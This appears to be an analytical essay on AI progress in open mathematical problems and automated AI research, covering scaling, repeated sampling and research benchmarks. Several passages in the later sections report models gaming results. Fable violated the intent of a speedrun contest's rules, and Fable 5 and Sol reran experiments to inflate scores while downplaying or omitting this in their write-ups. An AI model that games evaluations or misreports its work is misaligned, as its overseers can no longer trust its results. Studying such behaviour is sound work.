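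OpenAI announced ten results in August, but the only figure for how many problems it attempted is a rumour. In September, theHigherGeometer passed on a claim that the team had tried about 500, which would be a success rate of 2 per cent. OpenAI said that each of the ten results cost less than $2,000. If the rumour is right and each failed attempt cost up to the same amount, the cost per result, including failures, could have been as high as $100,000.

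### Weighing the explanations

OpenAI released its results in bulk, which explains the spike on 6 October, the sharpest feature of the chart, but not much else. Its internal model was already in use on 1 September, when the company assigned it all the open Millennium Prize problems. If the model produced the 372 results evenly between then and the release, it still produced about ten a day. The count of most-discussed problems covers half a year, so the release date hardly affects it.

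Attempting more problems raised the total. The Gemini sweep in January covered 700 problems and produced four or five new solutions. At that rate, OpenAI's 4,000 problems would have produced 23 to 29, but its model fully solved about 234. The larger number of problems accounts for a factor of nearly six, and a higher success rate for a factor of eight to ten. This calculation is crude, because the January problems all came from Erdős's list while OpenAI's came from across mathematics, and the computing spent on each problem probably differed. If OpenAI's problems were harder on average, the true improvement was larger.

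Neglect was a good explanation for the early successes, since an open problem may have had very little attention. In the benchmark *OEIS Open* (2026), 47 per cent of the conjectures concern integer sequences whose entries list no links or references, and one mathematician, Zhi-Wei Sun, proposed 37 per cent of all the conjectures. Tsoukalas and colleagues' formal proof search settled 44 of about 500 conjectures about integer sequences, or roughly 9 per cent, compared with 2.5 per cent of the Erdős statements. Gemini had selected those 500 or so conjectures partly because they were not famous.

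Neglect is a poor explanation for the second half of the year, because 32 of the 100 open problems mentioned most in papers were solved. Leech and colleagues also count 90 of the October release's results among the top 500 on a different list, ProofAtlas' *Top 500 Open Math Problems* (2026), which is ranked by having language models compare pairs of problems by importance. That ranking is not an expert consensus, but mathematicians recognised the problems too. Xiaolei Wu wrote in Proofs and Prompts that the group theory results covered almost all the major open problems in his field.

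The remaining possible explanation is the model itself. Willison (2026), in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, quotes OpenAI attributing its September effort partly to a "step change in performance of our internal model". In that effort, OpenAI's agents took about 88 hours to find a proof that smooth three-dimensional fluid flow can break down in finite time. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes the model behind this proof, and OpenAI says the same model produced the October results. A company's description of its own model is weak evidence, but the gap in success rates since January supports it, and so do the fixed-budget tests in which only the newest model solved any of Bloom's 68 conjectures.

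It is hard to separate the model's contribution from the effects of the budget and of knowing where to look. Wu had tried many times to get ChatGPT to settle whether Thompson's group F, a famous test case in group theory, has a property called amenability. OpenAI's model proved that it does not. Wu guessed that he had lacked either the newest model or enough tokens. OpenAI began its September effort after hearing rumours that others had resolved two Millennium Prize problems. Older models could also prove one of the August results once people knew that it was within reach.

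Later counts will also be harder to interpret because some mathematicians have become less involved. Noga Alon of Princeton, who has solved a few dozen Erdős problems, told Quanta Magazine that he has stopped trying now that AI solves them. Terence Tao has also stepped away from the Erdős site. If others do the same, AI's share of new solutions will rise even in months when the models do not improve.

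## Why some curves are smooth and others jump

The systems compared so far differ in ability, but researchers also plotted their results against different axes and scored them differently. The table compares the cases. A measure gives partial credit if a slightly better attempt at one instance scores slightly higher.

| Case | Axis | Measure | Partial credit on one instance? | Bound known? | Shape |
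|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural networks finding tours | Parameters or training compute | Excess length | Yes | Yes, the shortest tour | Smooth |
| Graph networks on random 3-SAT | Clauses per variable | Share of formulas solved | No | Roughly; solutions disappear near 4.27 | Gradual decline on small formulas, sudden drop on large ones |
| Language models on logic grids | Parameters | Share of puzzles solved | No | Yes, 100% | Smooth on small puzzles, flat near zero on large ones |
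| Human-designed SAT solvers | Year | Formulas solved | No | Yes, the size of the set | Fairly smooth, with a few jumps |
| SATLUTION | Editing cycles | Running time with penalties | Yes | No | Smooth, with diminishing returns |
| Packing 26 circles | Successive systems | Sum of radii | Yes | No proven optimum | Capped |
| Minimum overlap | Successive systems | Upper bound found | Yes | Yes, at least 0.379005 | Step-like |
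| 4 × 4 matrices | Year | Multiplications | Whole numbers only | Yes, at least 34 | Step-like |
| Very large matrices | Year | Exponent | Yes | Yes, since the 2026 proof that it is exactly 9/4 | Nearly flat, then a jump to 9/4 |
| Elliptic curves | Year | Highest known rank | Whole numbers only | No | Steps in bursts |
| Hadamard matrices | Year | Smallest undecided order | No | No | Step-like |
| 3SUM | Year | Exponent | Yes | Only that it is at least 1 | Flat at 2, then a tiny step |
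| 68 Erdős conjectures | Model | Share solved for $300 each | No | Yes, 100% | Zero for four models, 3% for the newest |
| 100 most-discussed problems | Year | Number resolved | No | Yes, 100 | Jump in 2026 |

Smooth curves mostly come from measures that give partial credit or from averages over many instances. Jumps are common when a chart tracks a single object. The exponent for very large matrices is an exception because it fell abruptly even though it can reflect improvements of any size.

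### Steps that must all be right

Suppose a task needs k correct steps and a single mistake ruins it. If a system gets each step right with probability p, independently of the others, it completes the task with probability $p^k$. The table gives this probability for 50 steps. The last column gives the number of steps at which the system would have an even chance of success.

| p | Chance of getting all 50 steps right | Steps with an even chance |
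|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.5% | 7 |
| 0.92 | 1.5% | 8 |
| 0.94 | 4.5% | 11 |
| 0.96 | 13.0% | 17 |
| 0.98 | 36.4% | 34 |
| 0.99 | 60.5% | 69 |

If a system must get 50 independent steps right to solve a task, and gets each one right with probability p, its success rate is p^50. Raising p from 0.90 to 0.94 then adds 4 percentage points to the success rate, while raising it from 0.98 to 0.99 adds 24. On a test of 100 such tasks, a system with p = 0.90 has a 60 per cent chance of solving none, and so of getting the same score as a system with no ability at all.

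How sudden the rise looks also depends on the horizontal axis. The success rate on a task of k steps is roughly $e^{-k\varepsilon}$, where ε is the error rate per step. Raising it from 10 to 90 per cent takes a 22-fold cut in ε, whatever the length of the task. If ε falls as a power of training compute with an exponent of 0.5, that cut takes about 480 times the compute. Under such a power law, the curve for a longer task rises at a higher level of compute but is no steeper on a logarithmic axis, so a jump within a narrow range of compute must have another explanation.

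One possible cause of a jump is a program that checks each step. If it catches every wrong step and the model gets a second, independent try, a step fails only when both tries do. If each try has a 0.90 chance of being right, the chance of getting past a step rises to 1 − 0.1², or 0.99, and success over 50 steps rises from 0.5 to 60.5 per cent with the same model. Without the checks, the model would need about 194 complete attempts, on average, to succeed once.

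Real models don't have a constant error rate. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) gave language models the simple task of looking up numbers in a list and keeping a running total. Most models got the first step right almost every time, but even the best of those that answered without first reasoning fell below 50 per cent accuracy within 15 turns. When the researchers put wrong totals into the record of earlier turns, the models made more errors later. Wrong totals did not have this effect on models that reasoned before answering, and GPT-5 could carry out more than 2,100 steps.

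The formula can still be a useful approximation for tasks that are not simple chains of steps. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) uses it as a baseline for a set of mathematical programming puzzles. Solving these often depends more on finding one correct simplification than on completing a long derivation without errors, but the paper notes that real models come close to the formula.

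### The debate on emergent abilities

The best-known dispute about jumps concerns language models in general. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that nobody could predict it by extrapolating from the smaller models' results. For example, GPT-3's accuracy at adding and subtracting three-digit numbers stayed close to zero in small versions and rose sharply at 13 billion parameters. On a test about the meaning of words in context, even the 175-billion-parameter version did no better than guessing. GPT-3's developers suspected that its design was the cause, but Google's PaLM, which had a similar design and 540 billion parameters, later beat chance.

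In 2023, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, replied that the scoring created the jumps. They assumed that loss per token falls as a power of the number of parameters N. If an answer counts only when all L of its tokens are right, then

$$\text{accuracy}(N) \approx e^{-L\,(c/N)^{a}},$$

where a and c are positive constants. This is $p^k$ again, with tokens as the steps. When they scored GPT-3's arithmetic by how far each answer was from the correct string of digits, the jump turned into gradual improvement. With more test questions, they also found that the small versions were sometimes right. The versions they could test were far apart in size, with nothing between 6.7 and 175 billion parameters, so even a gradual rise could look sudden.

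"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" found that more than 92 per cent of the emergent abilities claimed on BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests, appeared under just two scores. One requires an exact match, and the other gives full marks if the model assigns the correct option the highest probability and zero otherwise. With two options, a rise in the correct one's probability from 0.49 to 0.51 turns a zero into full marks. This partly answers an earlier objection from Wei and colleagues, that a lack of partial credit for long answers could not explain jumps on multiple-choice tests.

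Later experiments found jumps that remain under continuous scoring. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) describes a study by Du and colleagues in which some abilities appeared only once the loss had fallen below a threshold, even with continuous scores. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025), Zhao, Qin and colleagues trained hundreds of small networks to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40 digits. Networks of the same size, trained from different random starting points, fell into two clusters, one that could add the longer numbers and one that mostly failed. The clusters remained when the researchers replaced accuracy with a continuous error score. As the networks grew, the share in the successful cluster rose gradually, but the most common result jumped from one cluster to the other. A chart with one network per size can therefore jump at a size that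 depends largely on chance.

Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, traced some sudden jumps in performance to models learning which earlier tokens to draw on. They followed 50 training runs of Pythia, a family of small open language models. On tasks such as continuing a repeated sequence, the probability of the correct next token stayed tiny for much of the training, then rose sharply between two saved versions of the model. Copying the newly learned attention pattern into the version saved just before the jump recovered most of the improvement. Larger models made the jump earlier on average, and more of them made it at all.

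All-or-nothing scoring causes some jumps. Others happen in the network itself, though the evidence for these comes from small models and simple tasks. *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (2026) also reports sudden switches in behaviour that persisted under continuous scores, but performance on ten common datasets was stable throughout training.

### Averages over many problems

Coverage, the share of problems solved at least once, can be smooth even though it gives no partial credit. If a model solves problem i with probability $p_i$ per attempt and the attempts are independent, expected coverage of M problems after n attempts each is

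$$\text{coverage}(n) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\bigl[1-(1-p_i)^n\bigr].$$

Each problem's curve rises fairly abruptly, centred on about $1/p_i$ attempts. The table shows four problems with very different success rates and compares their average with what a single shared rate of 2.8 per cent would give.

| Attempts | p = 0.1 | p = 0.01 | p = 0.001 | p = 0.0001 | Average | Shared rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
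| 1 | 10% | 1% | 0.1% | 0.01% | 2.8% | 2.8% |
| 10 | 65% | 10% | 1% | 0.1% | 18.9% | 24.5% |
| 100 | 100% | 63% | 10% | 1% | 43.5% | 94.0% |
| 1,000 | 100% | 100% | 63% | 10% | 68.2% | 100% |
| 10,000 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 63% | 90.8% | 100% |

Each tenfold increase in attempts makes roughly one more problem solvable, so the average rises almost linearly with the logarithm of the number of attempts. Bay and Yearick (2026) prove in *When More Sampling Hurts* that, for the same average success rate, coverage with more than one attempt is always lower when problems vary in difficulty.

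Whether the average follows a power law depends on how success rates are distributed among the hardest problems. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) proves that, under mild conditions, the share of problems still unsolved after n attempts each falls as $n^{-b}$ for large n exactly when the density of single-attempt success rates p behaves like $p^{\,b-1}$ near zero. If success rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1, b is 1 and the unsolved share is exactly 1/(n + 1), so 9 attempts leave 10 per cent unsolved and 99 leave 1 per cent. If b is 0.5, there are more very hard problems, and ten times the attempts cut the unsolved share only to about a third of what it was. This is the same form as an ordinary scaling law, with attempts in place of training compute.

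If no problem has a success rate near zero, the unsolved share eventually falls exponentially as attempts increase, faster than any power law. Coverage levels off below 100 per cent if the model can never solve some of the problems, though a better model may still solve them.

### Studies of repeated sampling

The first large study was by Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Monkeys*, who drew up to 10,000 answers per problem from open models. Coverage rose smoothly over four orders of magnitude, and in most cases roughly followed

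$$\text{coverage} \approx e^{-a\,n^{-b}}.$$

Gemma 2B, a small Google model, solved 0.02 per cent of the programming contest problems in CodeContests with one attempt at each, and 7.1 per cent with 10,000. If every problem had the same 0.02 per cent chance of being solved on each attempt, it would have solved 86 per cent with 10,000. Pythia models solved no CodeContests problem in 10,000 attempts, although one of them reached 57 per cent on MATH, a set of mathematics problems.

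As with the logic grids, picking out the correct answer was harder than producing it once. When Brown and colleagues went from 100 to 10,000 answers per MATH problem with a small Llama model, the share of problems with at least one correct answer rose from 82.9 to 98.4 per cent. When majority voting or a learned scoring model chose the final answer, the share answered correctly rose at most from 40.5 to 41.4 per cent. Voting picks the model's most common answer, so its accuracy levels off at the share of problems for which that answer is right. Constructions and Lean proofs avoid this limit because a program can check every attempt.

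Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025) showed in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* why fitting a straight line on logarithmic axes to a small number of samples can mispredict coverage. The unsolved share may be the sum of a large term that shrinks quickly and a small one that shrinks slowly. A short experiment mostly measures the large term, but the small one determines coverage after many attempts. They instead fitted a distribution of success rates across problems and used more of their samples on the hardest ones, which gave better forecasts.

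Training compute and attempts also interact. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) models the share Q of programming problems solved with training compute C and k attempts as

$$\log(-\log Q) = \log A + \alpha\log C + \beta\log k + \delta\,\log C\,\log k.$$

The last term is included because extra attempts helped more when the model had more training compute. *Hinted Scaling Laws* (2026) uses coverage at several numbers of attempts to forecast the single-attempt accuracy of larger models. These forecasts generally improved on a baseline, though the paper's main method did better.

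*What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify* (Singh and Singh, 2026) proves that results from a fixed number of attempts per problem generally do not determine coverage, the share of problems solved at least once, at a larger number of attempts, even with unlimited problems. For instance, a problem with a success rate of 0.001 goes unsolved in 16 attempts 98 per cent of the time, so it usually looks the same as an impossible one, but 1,000 attempts would probably solve it. In four test cases, results from 16 attempts left the share of problems unsolved after 1,000 attempts uncertain by factors from 1.5 to more than 2,600. Forecasts beyond the data therefore depend on an assumption about how many very hard problems there are.

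### The repeated attempts on Erdős problems

GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 14 of 192 attempts, or 7.3 per cent, across the five conjectures it solved and the 56 others that Adamczewski and Bloom tried more than once. If every conjecture had shared that rate, the coverage formula gives a chance of about 2 in a million that all 172 attempts on the 56 would fail. The 14 successes would also have been spread over about a dozen conjectures. Differences in budgets and settings between attempts can hardly explain why the model solved two conjectures every time and never solved the 56.

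If the observed rates are the true rates, the curve would instead look capped almost from the start. Two conjectures have a rate of 1, one has a rate of 1/2, two have 1/3 and the rest have 0. Expected coverage of the 61 conjectures is therefore 5.2 per cent with one attempt each and 7.0 per cent with three, and it can never exceed 8.2 per cent.

But these failures do not establish a success rate of zero. If each attempt at any of the 56 conjectures had a 1.7 per cent chance of success, 172 failures in a row would still happen about one time in 20. At that rate, 100 attempts at each conjecture would solve about 46 of them. The existing data are consistent with both this possibility and a permanent stop at five. Those 5,600 attempts would cost about $6 million, based on the average so far of roughly $1,100 per attempt.

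AI agents' results on software tasks also depend heavily on the task. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) cites an analysis of repeated runs collected by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. In 83 per cent of cases, a model's runs on a task all succeeded or all failed, compared with about 60 per cent expected if the runs were independent.

In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), Ord proposed that an agent fails at a constant rate per unit of task length, which is another form of the $p^k$ formula. Later fits seemed to show that the failure rate falls as a task goes on. Zhao proves that a mixture of tasks with different constant failure rates can produce the same curve, because the long tasks that agents complete are mostly ones that are easy for their length.

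### Jumps that measurement cannot explain

The exponent of matrix multiplication is a continuous measure, and researchers had lowered it by tiny amounts for decades before OpenAI lowered it to 9/4, the proven minimum. The jump is therefore not a result of how progress was scored. Averaging over problems would not have smoothed it either, because there was only one quantity to improve.

A new idea can also cause a jump in an average, because it can raise the success rates of a whole class of problems at once. Coverage rises smoothly when problems become solvable at different times. Suppose 100 problems all depend on the same missing lemma, and a model solves each with probability 0.001 per attempt without it and 0.5 with it. With ten attempts per problem, the model would solve about one of the 100 before it has the lemma and nearly all of them afterwards.

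In several of the cases, a single advance seems to have produced a jump. One round of rewritten heuristics raised the number of register-allocation formulas AutoModSAT solved from 5 to 18 out of 20. Once Elkies had the right family of elliptic curves, he found curves of rank 25 to 28 within eleven days. The proof of the Unique Games Conjecture tightened the limits for a large class of approximation problems at once.

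Such a jump could still reflect a gradual change if each generation of models is somewhat more likely to find the idea. Testing this requires many runs of older and newer models on the same problem. On the hypergraph problem, the three older models never succeeded, but they made only 12 attempts between them. If each attempt had a 20 per cent chance of success, there would still be about a 7 per cent chance that all 12 failed.

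Testing older models on the same problems can also show that a jump is partly due to which problems people thought to try. For example, after OpenAI announced its August 2026 results, older models proved one of them.

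## What this implies for forecasts of automated research

Many forecasts of very fast AI progress assume that AI systems will take over research from people, especially research on AI itself. Some of this research resembles the searches for cap sets and faster SAT solvers, because a computer can score the results. AI's success on hard combinatorial problems is stronger evidence that AI can automate research if such work makes up a large share of research, and if scoring is reliable and takes few resources.

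### Searches with a score

AlphaEvolve, the program-search system that Georgiev and colleagues tried on 67 mathematical problems, has also improved Google's own software. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) describes a rule the system wrote for assigning jobs to machines in the company's data centres, which frees up 0.7 per cent of Google's computing capacity on average. The system also sped up a kernel, a small routine that AI chips run repeatedly, by 23 per cent, which cut the training time of Google's language model Gemini by 1 per cent. It sped up another kernel, FlashAttention, by up to 32.5 per cent. Optimising such kernels used to take experts weeks, but took days with automated experiments.

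A 23 per cent gain on the kernel became a 1 per cent gain in training because the kernel takes up only about 5 per cent of training time. Even an infinitely fast kernel would save at most that 5 per cent. Large savings from this sort of work therefore require many separate improvements.

According to Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026), engineers were regularly using the system to design the company's AI chips by May 2026. It had also taken two days, instead of months, to find better rules for what to keep in fast memory. The payments company Klarna used it to double the training speed of one of its largest models.

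Other systems have had similar successes. TTT-Discover, which trains a model on a single problem, wrote a kernel for the protein-folding program AlphaFold that ran over 15 per cent faster than the best human version. *An apple picking model for AI R&D* quotes the engineers who set that task, who said the strategy was similar to that of the best humans, "but executed better". The post contrasts such gains with deeper advances like Muon, a new way of updating a network's weights that people developed in 2024. Muon cut training time by 21 per cent in a public contest to train a small language model quickly.

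These examples show that program search can speed up AI development, but not by how much. METR (2026) noted in July that such contributions are hard to compare with human effort and that people mostly report the successes.

### When the score is noisy

Extra attempts raise coverage when a program can check every answer exactly, but they can produce false discoveries when each score comes from training a neural network. A verifier gives a cap set the same score every time, whereas training the same network twice with different random starting weights gives two different scores. The best result from many experiments is therefore partly due to luck. If a researcher tries ten changes that have no effect, the best will still beat the average by about 1.5 standard deviations of the noise, and the best of a hundred by about 2.5. Averaging repeated runs helps, but halving the noise takes four times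 as many runs, and each run can last from minutes for a tiny model to weeks for a leading one.

*Measuring Autonomous AI Research*, by the AI company Prime Intellect, tested how well models cope with this. In 153 attempts, 18 models tried to reduce the number of training steps that a language model with 124 million parameters needs to reach a fixed loss. They had no internet access and started from a recipe that takes 3,290 steps, while the best human recipe takes 2,600. To claim a record, an agent had to train the small model eight times and beat the target on average, by a margin that luck alone would produce about once in a thousand tries. The table shows how much of the gap between the two recipes some of the models closed.

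| Model | Gap closed after one day | Gap closed in the end | Length of the best run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 41% | 82% | 8.7 days |
| Claude Opus 5 | 36% | 54% | 2.9 days |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 16% | 39% | 3.0 days |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 19% | 36% | 6.1 days |
| GPT-5.5 | 8% | 8% | 1.1 days |

None of the runs produced a fundamentally new method, and almost all the models found similar ideas. Stronger models tested borderline results several times and retried rejected ideas after the rest of the recipe had changed. Weaker ones dropped an idea after one unlucky run or a crash they had caused. Fable 5's best run used about 1,700 hours of processor time on expensive GPUs.

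The results favour the models somewhat, because Prime Intellect usually started at least three runs per model and continued only the promising ones. The company is also not strongly convinced that recipes from this contest would help train large models.

A good score can also come from a loophole. *Fable is SOTA at CIFAR speedrun and specification gaming* describes a contest to train a small image classifier as fast as possible. Fable cut the record from 1.98 to 1.828 seconds with a legitimate new technique, but several of its other apparent gains came from violating the intent of the rules, and people had to regrade its work.

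### Rediscovering a training method

Epoch AI's InnovationEval tests whether a model can invent a new method rather than improve an existing recipe. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) report that GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each got 3,000 hours of graphics-processor time to invent a technique for post-training, the stage that turns a raw language model into a useful one. The models' techniques were compared with SDPO, a recent human invention in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. Neither model had seen the SDPO paper or could search the internet.

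On a generous reading, Sol achieved 35 per cent of SDPO's gain over a strong baseline. But its method slowed training, and at equal training times the figure was 15 per cent. Even that smaller gain seems to have come from methods Sol already knew. Owen (2026), in the full report of the same name, puts Fable 5's gain at 2 per cent, which Owen and Bye treat as no improvement.

Both models reran nearly identical experiments until chance gave them a better score, and their transcripts show they knew this would inflate the result. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Its write-up mentioned them only in passing, and Sol's write-up left out its own reruns. A laboratory that used such agents would have to check every result, which would take up some of the time the agents save.

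The training data of two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, probably included the SDPO paper. Astra scored highest of all the models by partly rebuilding the method, but it still fell short of the original. Fable 5.1 tried to implement SDPO and gave up after several bad results. Having the idea was not enough to match the original, so it is hard to attribute the first two models' failure to a lack of creativity alone.

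The test covers one invention, and the comparison sets a high bar for the models. SDPO worked well enough to publish, and the comparison leaves out people who spent similar effort on ideas that failed. It would be fairer to compare the models with several human teams given the same baseline and budget.

### Two questions without a score

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, used tasks without a score. They gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished conference papers. One question was how the personas of language models are structured and how far people can control them. The other was how to detect when a model for tabular data is receiving data unlike what it was built for. Each agent had six days, $3,000 for model calls, and access to graphics processors and the web. The researchers who wrote the original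 papers then graded the results as they would a conference submission.

The agents read the literature, repaired broken computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments without human help on the engineering. Their first hypotheses resembled those of the human researchers. But on a scale from 1 to 6, the two papers scored 2 and 1, both clear rejections.

The agents gave up too early on their best ideas. The agent working on personas had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. Both agents tested ambitious hypotheses on small datasets, often ones they had made up themselves, and dropped them within ten hours when the results were poor. They then presented the weak negative results as findings. Neither spent half of its budget for model calls.

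Each agent could also ask a copy of the model to review its draft. These reviews never recommended acceptance, and they raised many of the faults that the human graders later found. The agents responded by adding caveats instead of starting again. Kirgis and colleagues see a possible generator–verifier gap, meaning that the model may be better at judging research than at producing it. If AI reviewers can recognise good research, developers could use their judgements to train AI agents to do better research. However, both papers were bad, so a reviewer that rejects everything would have looked just as accurate.

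The graders may have been harsher because they knew an AI had written the papers and because they had their own preferred answers. Two papers are also a tiny sample. When one experiment was repeated with GPT-5.6 Sol and different agent software, nearly all the failures recurred, so the choice of model and software probably doesn't explain them.

Kirgis and colleagues found that the engineering was complete, while Owen and Bye found that carrying out a known idea was still a bottleneck. These findings are compatible, because getting experiments to run is easier than getting a method to perform as well as it did for its inventors.

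Newer tests support the same conclusion. METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), added tasks that need more judgement. In one, models designed new AI evaluations. METR's staff judged none of the evaluations useful, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026). Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that Epoch AI also tried six models on its own staff's work, and none met its standard for an employee.

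### Faster research with people still in charge

AI can speed up research a great deal without passing any of these tests. METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic and estimate in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that the company is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR would not be surprised if the true figure were near 1.3 or 3 times, and guesses that AI causes about 80 per cent of the current acceleration.

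The main public evidence is a combined benchmark score that has grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Including other companies' models lowers the estimate to 1.4. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check the conclusion. Lorica (2026) also points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers.

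Doubling the pace of overall progress requires a much larger increase in research labour. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, reasons that better algorithms and more training compute both contribute to progress, so if compute grows no faster than before, algorithms must improve two to three times as fast. Finding better algorithms takes labour and experiments. If the two matter equally and experiments don't speed up, labour must increase by the square of that factor, or four to nine times. Cotra raises this to roughly ten times because the easy improvements run out sooner at the faster pace. This estimate comes from a simple model, though Anthropic's staff informally report a similar figure of about twelve.

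OpenAI's data on its own research are less striking. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents, working without help, finished 46 per cent of research tasks that take a person two to four hours, and failed 75 per cent of complex coding tasks for running models. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares estimates of the length of task at which models succeed 80 per cent of the time. The length estimated from benchmarks is 33 times the length measured inside OpenAI and 41 times the length measured inside Google. These gaps don't make the benchmarks wrong, because real tasks differ from benchmark tasks in many ways, but a forecaster can't use one length in place of the other.

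### The return to research effort

Whether an acceleration continues depends on how quickly ideas get harder to find. Growth models often write this as

$$g_A = \theta\,R^{\lambda}\,A^{-\varphi}$$

Here A is algorithmic efficiency, or how much software achieves with a given amount of computation, and $g_A$ is its growth rate. R is research effort, and θ is a constant. The exponent λ describes how much extra effort speeds up progress, while φ describes how much harder each improvement gets as efficiency rises. For efficiency to grow at a steady rate, the two effects must cancel, so λ times the growth rate of effort, $g_R$, must equal φ times $g_A$. This gives the return to research:

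$$r = \frac{\lambda}{\varphi} = \frac{g_A}{g_R}$$

Each doubling of effort eventually produces r doublings of efficiency. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) uses the same ratio, so economists can estimate r from two growth rates.

If AI does all the research on a fixed stock of computers, doubling the software's efficiency doubles the number of AI researchers they can run. R then grows in proportion to A, and $g_A$ becomes proportional to $A^{\lambda-\varphi}$. Progress accelerates if r is above 1, because each improvement makes the next one come sooner, and slows if r is below 1, because ideas get harder to find faster than the AI workforce grows.

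Language models have too short a history to measure r well, so researchers at Epoch AI turned to older software. SAT solvers are useful because people can still run the old programs. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) cites an experiment in which 2019 solvers on hardware from about 1999 solved roughly as many formulas as early-2000s solvers on 2019 hardware. Two decades of better algorithms therefore helped about as much as two decades of better computers.

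*Estimating Idea Production* (2024) estimates r for five areas. The last column below, calculated from those estimates, shows how long the second doubling of efficiency would take if AI did all the research, the first doubling took 12 months and λ were 1.

| Area | Estimate of r | Months for the second doubling |
|---|---|---|
| Chess engines | 0.825 | 14 |
| Computer vision | 0.82 to 2.42 | 14 to 8 |
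| Reinforcement learning | 0.46 to 3.67 | 27 to 7 |
| SAT solvers | 1.28 to 6.90 | 10 to 7 |
| Linear programming | 0.25 to 3.10 | 102 to 8 |

The ranges are 90 per cent intervals, and three of the four include 1, so data on past software can't show whether automated research would accelerate or fade. For chess, the area with the best data, the central estimate is below 1. *GATE* (2025), a model of how AI automation affects the economy, uses 1.25 as its default, with wide uncertainty. If the first doubling takes a year, ten doublings take about 21 years with a return of 0.825 and about six years with a return of 1.25.

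Only the interval for SAT solvers lies entirely above 1, but it is weak evidence about AI research. The measured progress of solvers depends heavily on which formulas they are tested on, as the comparison of old competition winners showed. The shortcut of dividing two growth rates also assumes that progress has settled at a steady rate, so it overestimates the return in a field that is still finding easy improvements. *Estimating Idea Production* warns that the shortcut probably overstates the return for chess substantially. Researchers also join fields that are doing well, so effort and progress can rise together even where extra effort achieves little.

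The threshold of 1 applies when AI labour is the only input to research. If experiments matter as much as labour and the computing power for them is fixed, doubling the AI workforce raises total effort by only about 41 per cent. Progress then accelerates only if r is above 2. Better algorithms may also reduce the computing power that experiments need, which would put the threshold between 1 and 2.

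The formula also assumes smooth progress, but the exponent of matrix multiplication did not fall smoothly. An estimate of the return based on the exponent's history between 1990 and 2024 would have been near zero, yet OpenAI's proof lowered the exponent to 9/4 soon afterward.

### Forecasts and outcomes

Several forecasts that gave dates for advances in AI research can already be checked against results. A 2023 survey of almost 3,000 AI researchers, described in Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself*, predicted that AI could fine-tune an open language model on its own as early as 2028. By March 2026, agents in the benchmark PostTrainBench were building complete training pipelines and improving small models in ten hours on one graphics processor. The basic ability arrived about two years early, although Import AI's *ImportAI 449* (2026) reports that the agents did not do the work as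 well as people.

In *Automation of AI R&D* (August 2024), Owen interviewed AI researchers, who expected engineering to be easier to automate than generating ideas. The experiment by Kirgis and colleagues is consistent with that expectation. But when they surveyed their collaborators beforehand, nine of the eleven who answered expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't resolve. The agents overcame every technical obstacle except a bug in the software that ran them. The survey respondents also gave a median chance of 30 per cent that a paper would earn at least a weak acceptance. The two rejections are consistent with that estimate, since they would happen about half the time if the results were independent.

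Forecasts of the speed of AI progress were too low in 2026. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026, while METR estimated a factor of about 2 for Anthropic. In early 2026, the post *I underestimated AI capabilities again* said it was no longer plausible that agents would still fail half of all 24-hour software tasks at the end of the year. By February, Claude Opus 4.6 had at least once solved 14 of 19 tasks longer than eight hours.

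In autumn 2025, OpenAI set a goal of having an automated "research intern" by September 2026, and its *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that it met the goal. The paper defines an intern as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that take a skilled person days. The definition does not include a success rate, and two months later OpenAI's agents still failed more than half of the two-to-four-hour tasks. The company aims to have an automated researcher by March 2028. Readers could learn little from a similar announcement then unless OpenAI fixes the tasks and the required success rate in advance.

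None of these forecasts covers open problems in mathematics. A simple extrapolation would have badly underestimated progress on them, because more of the most-discussed problems were solved in half a year than in the previous three decades.

### What to forecast separately

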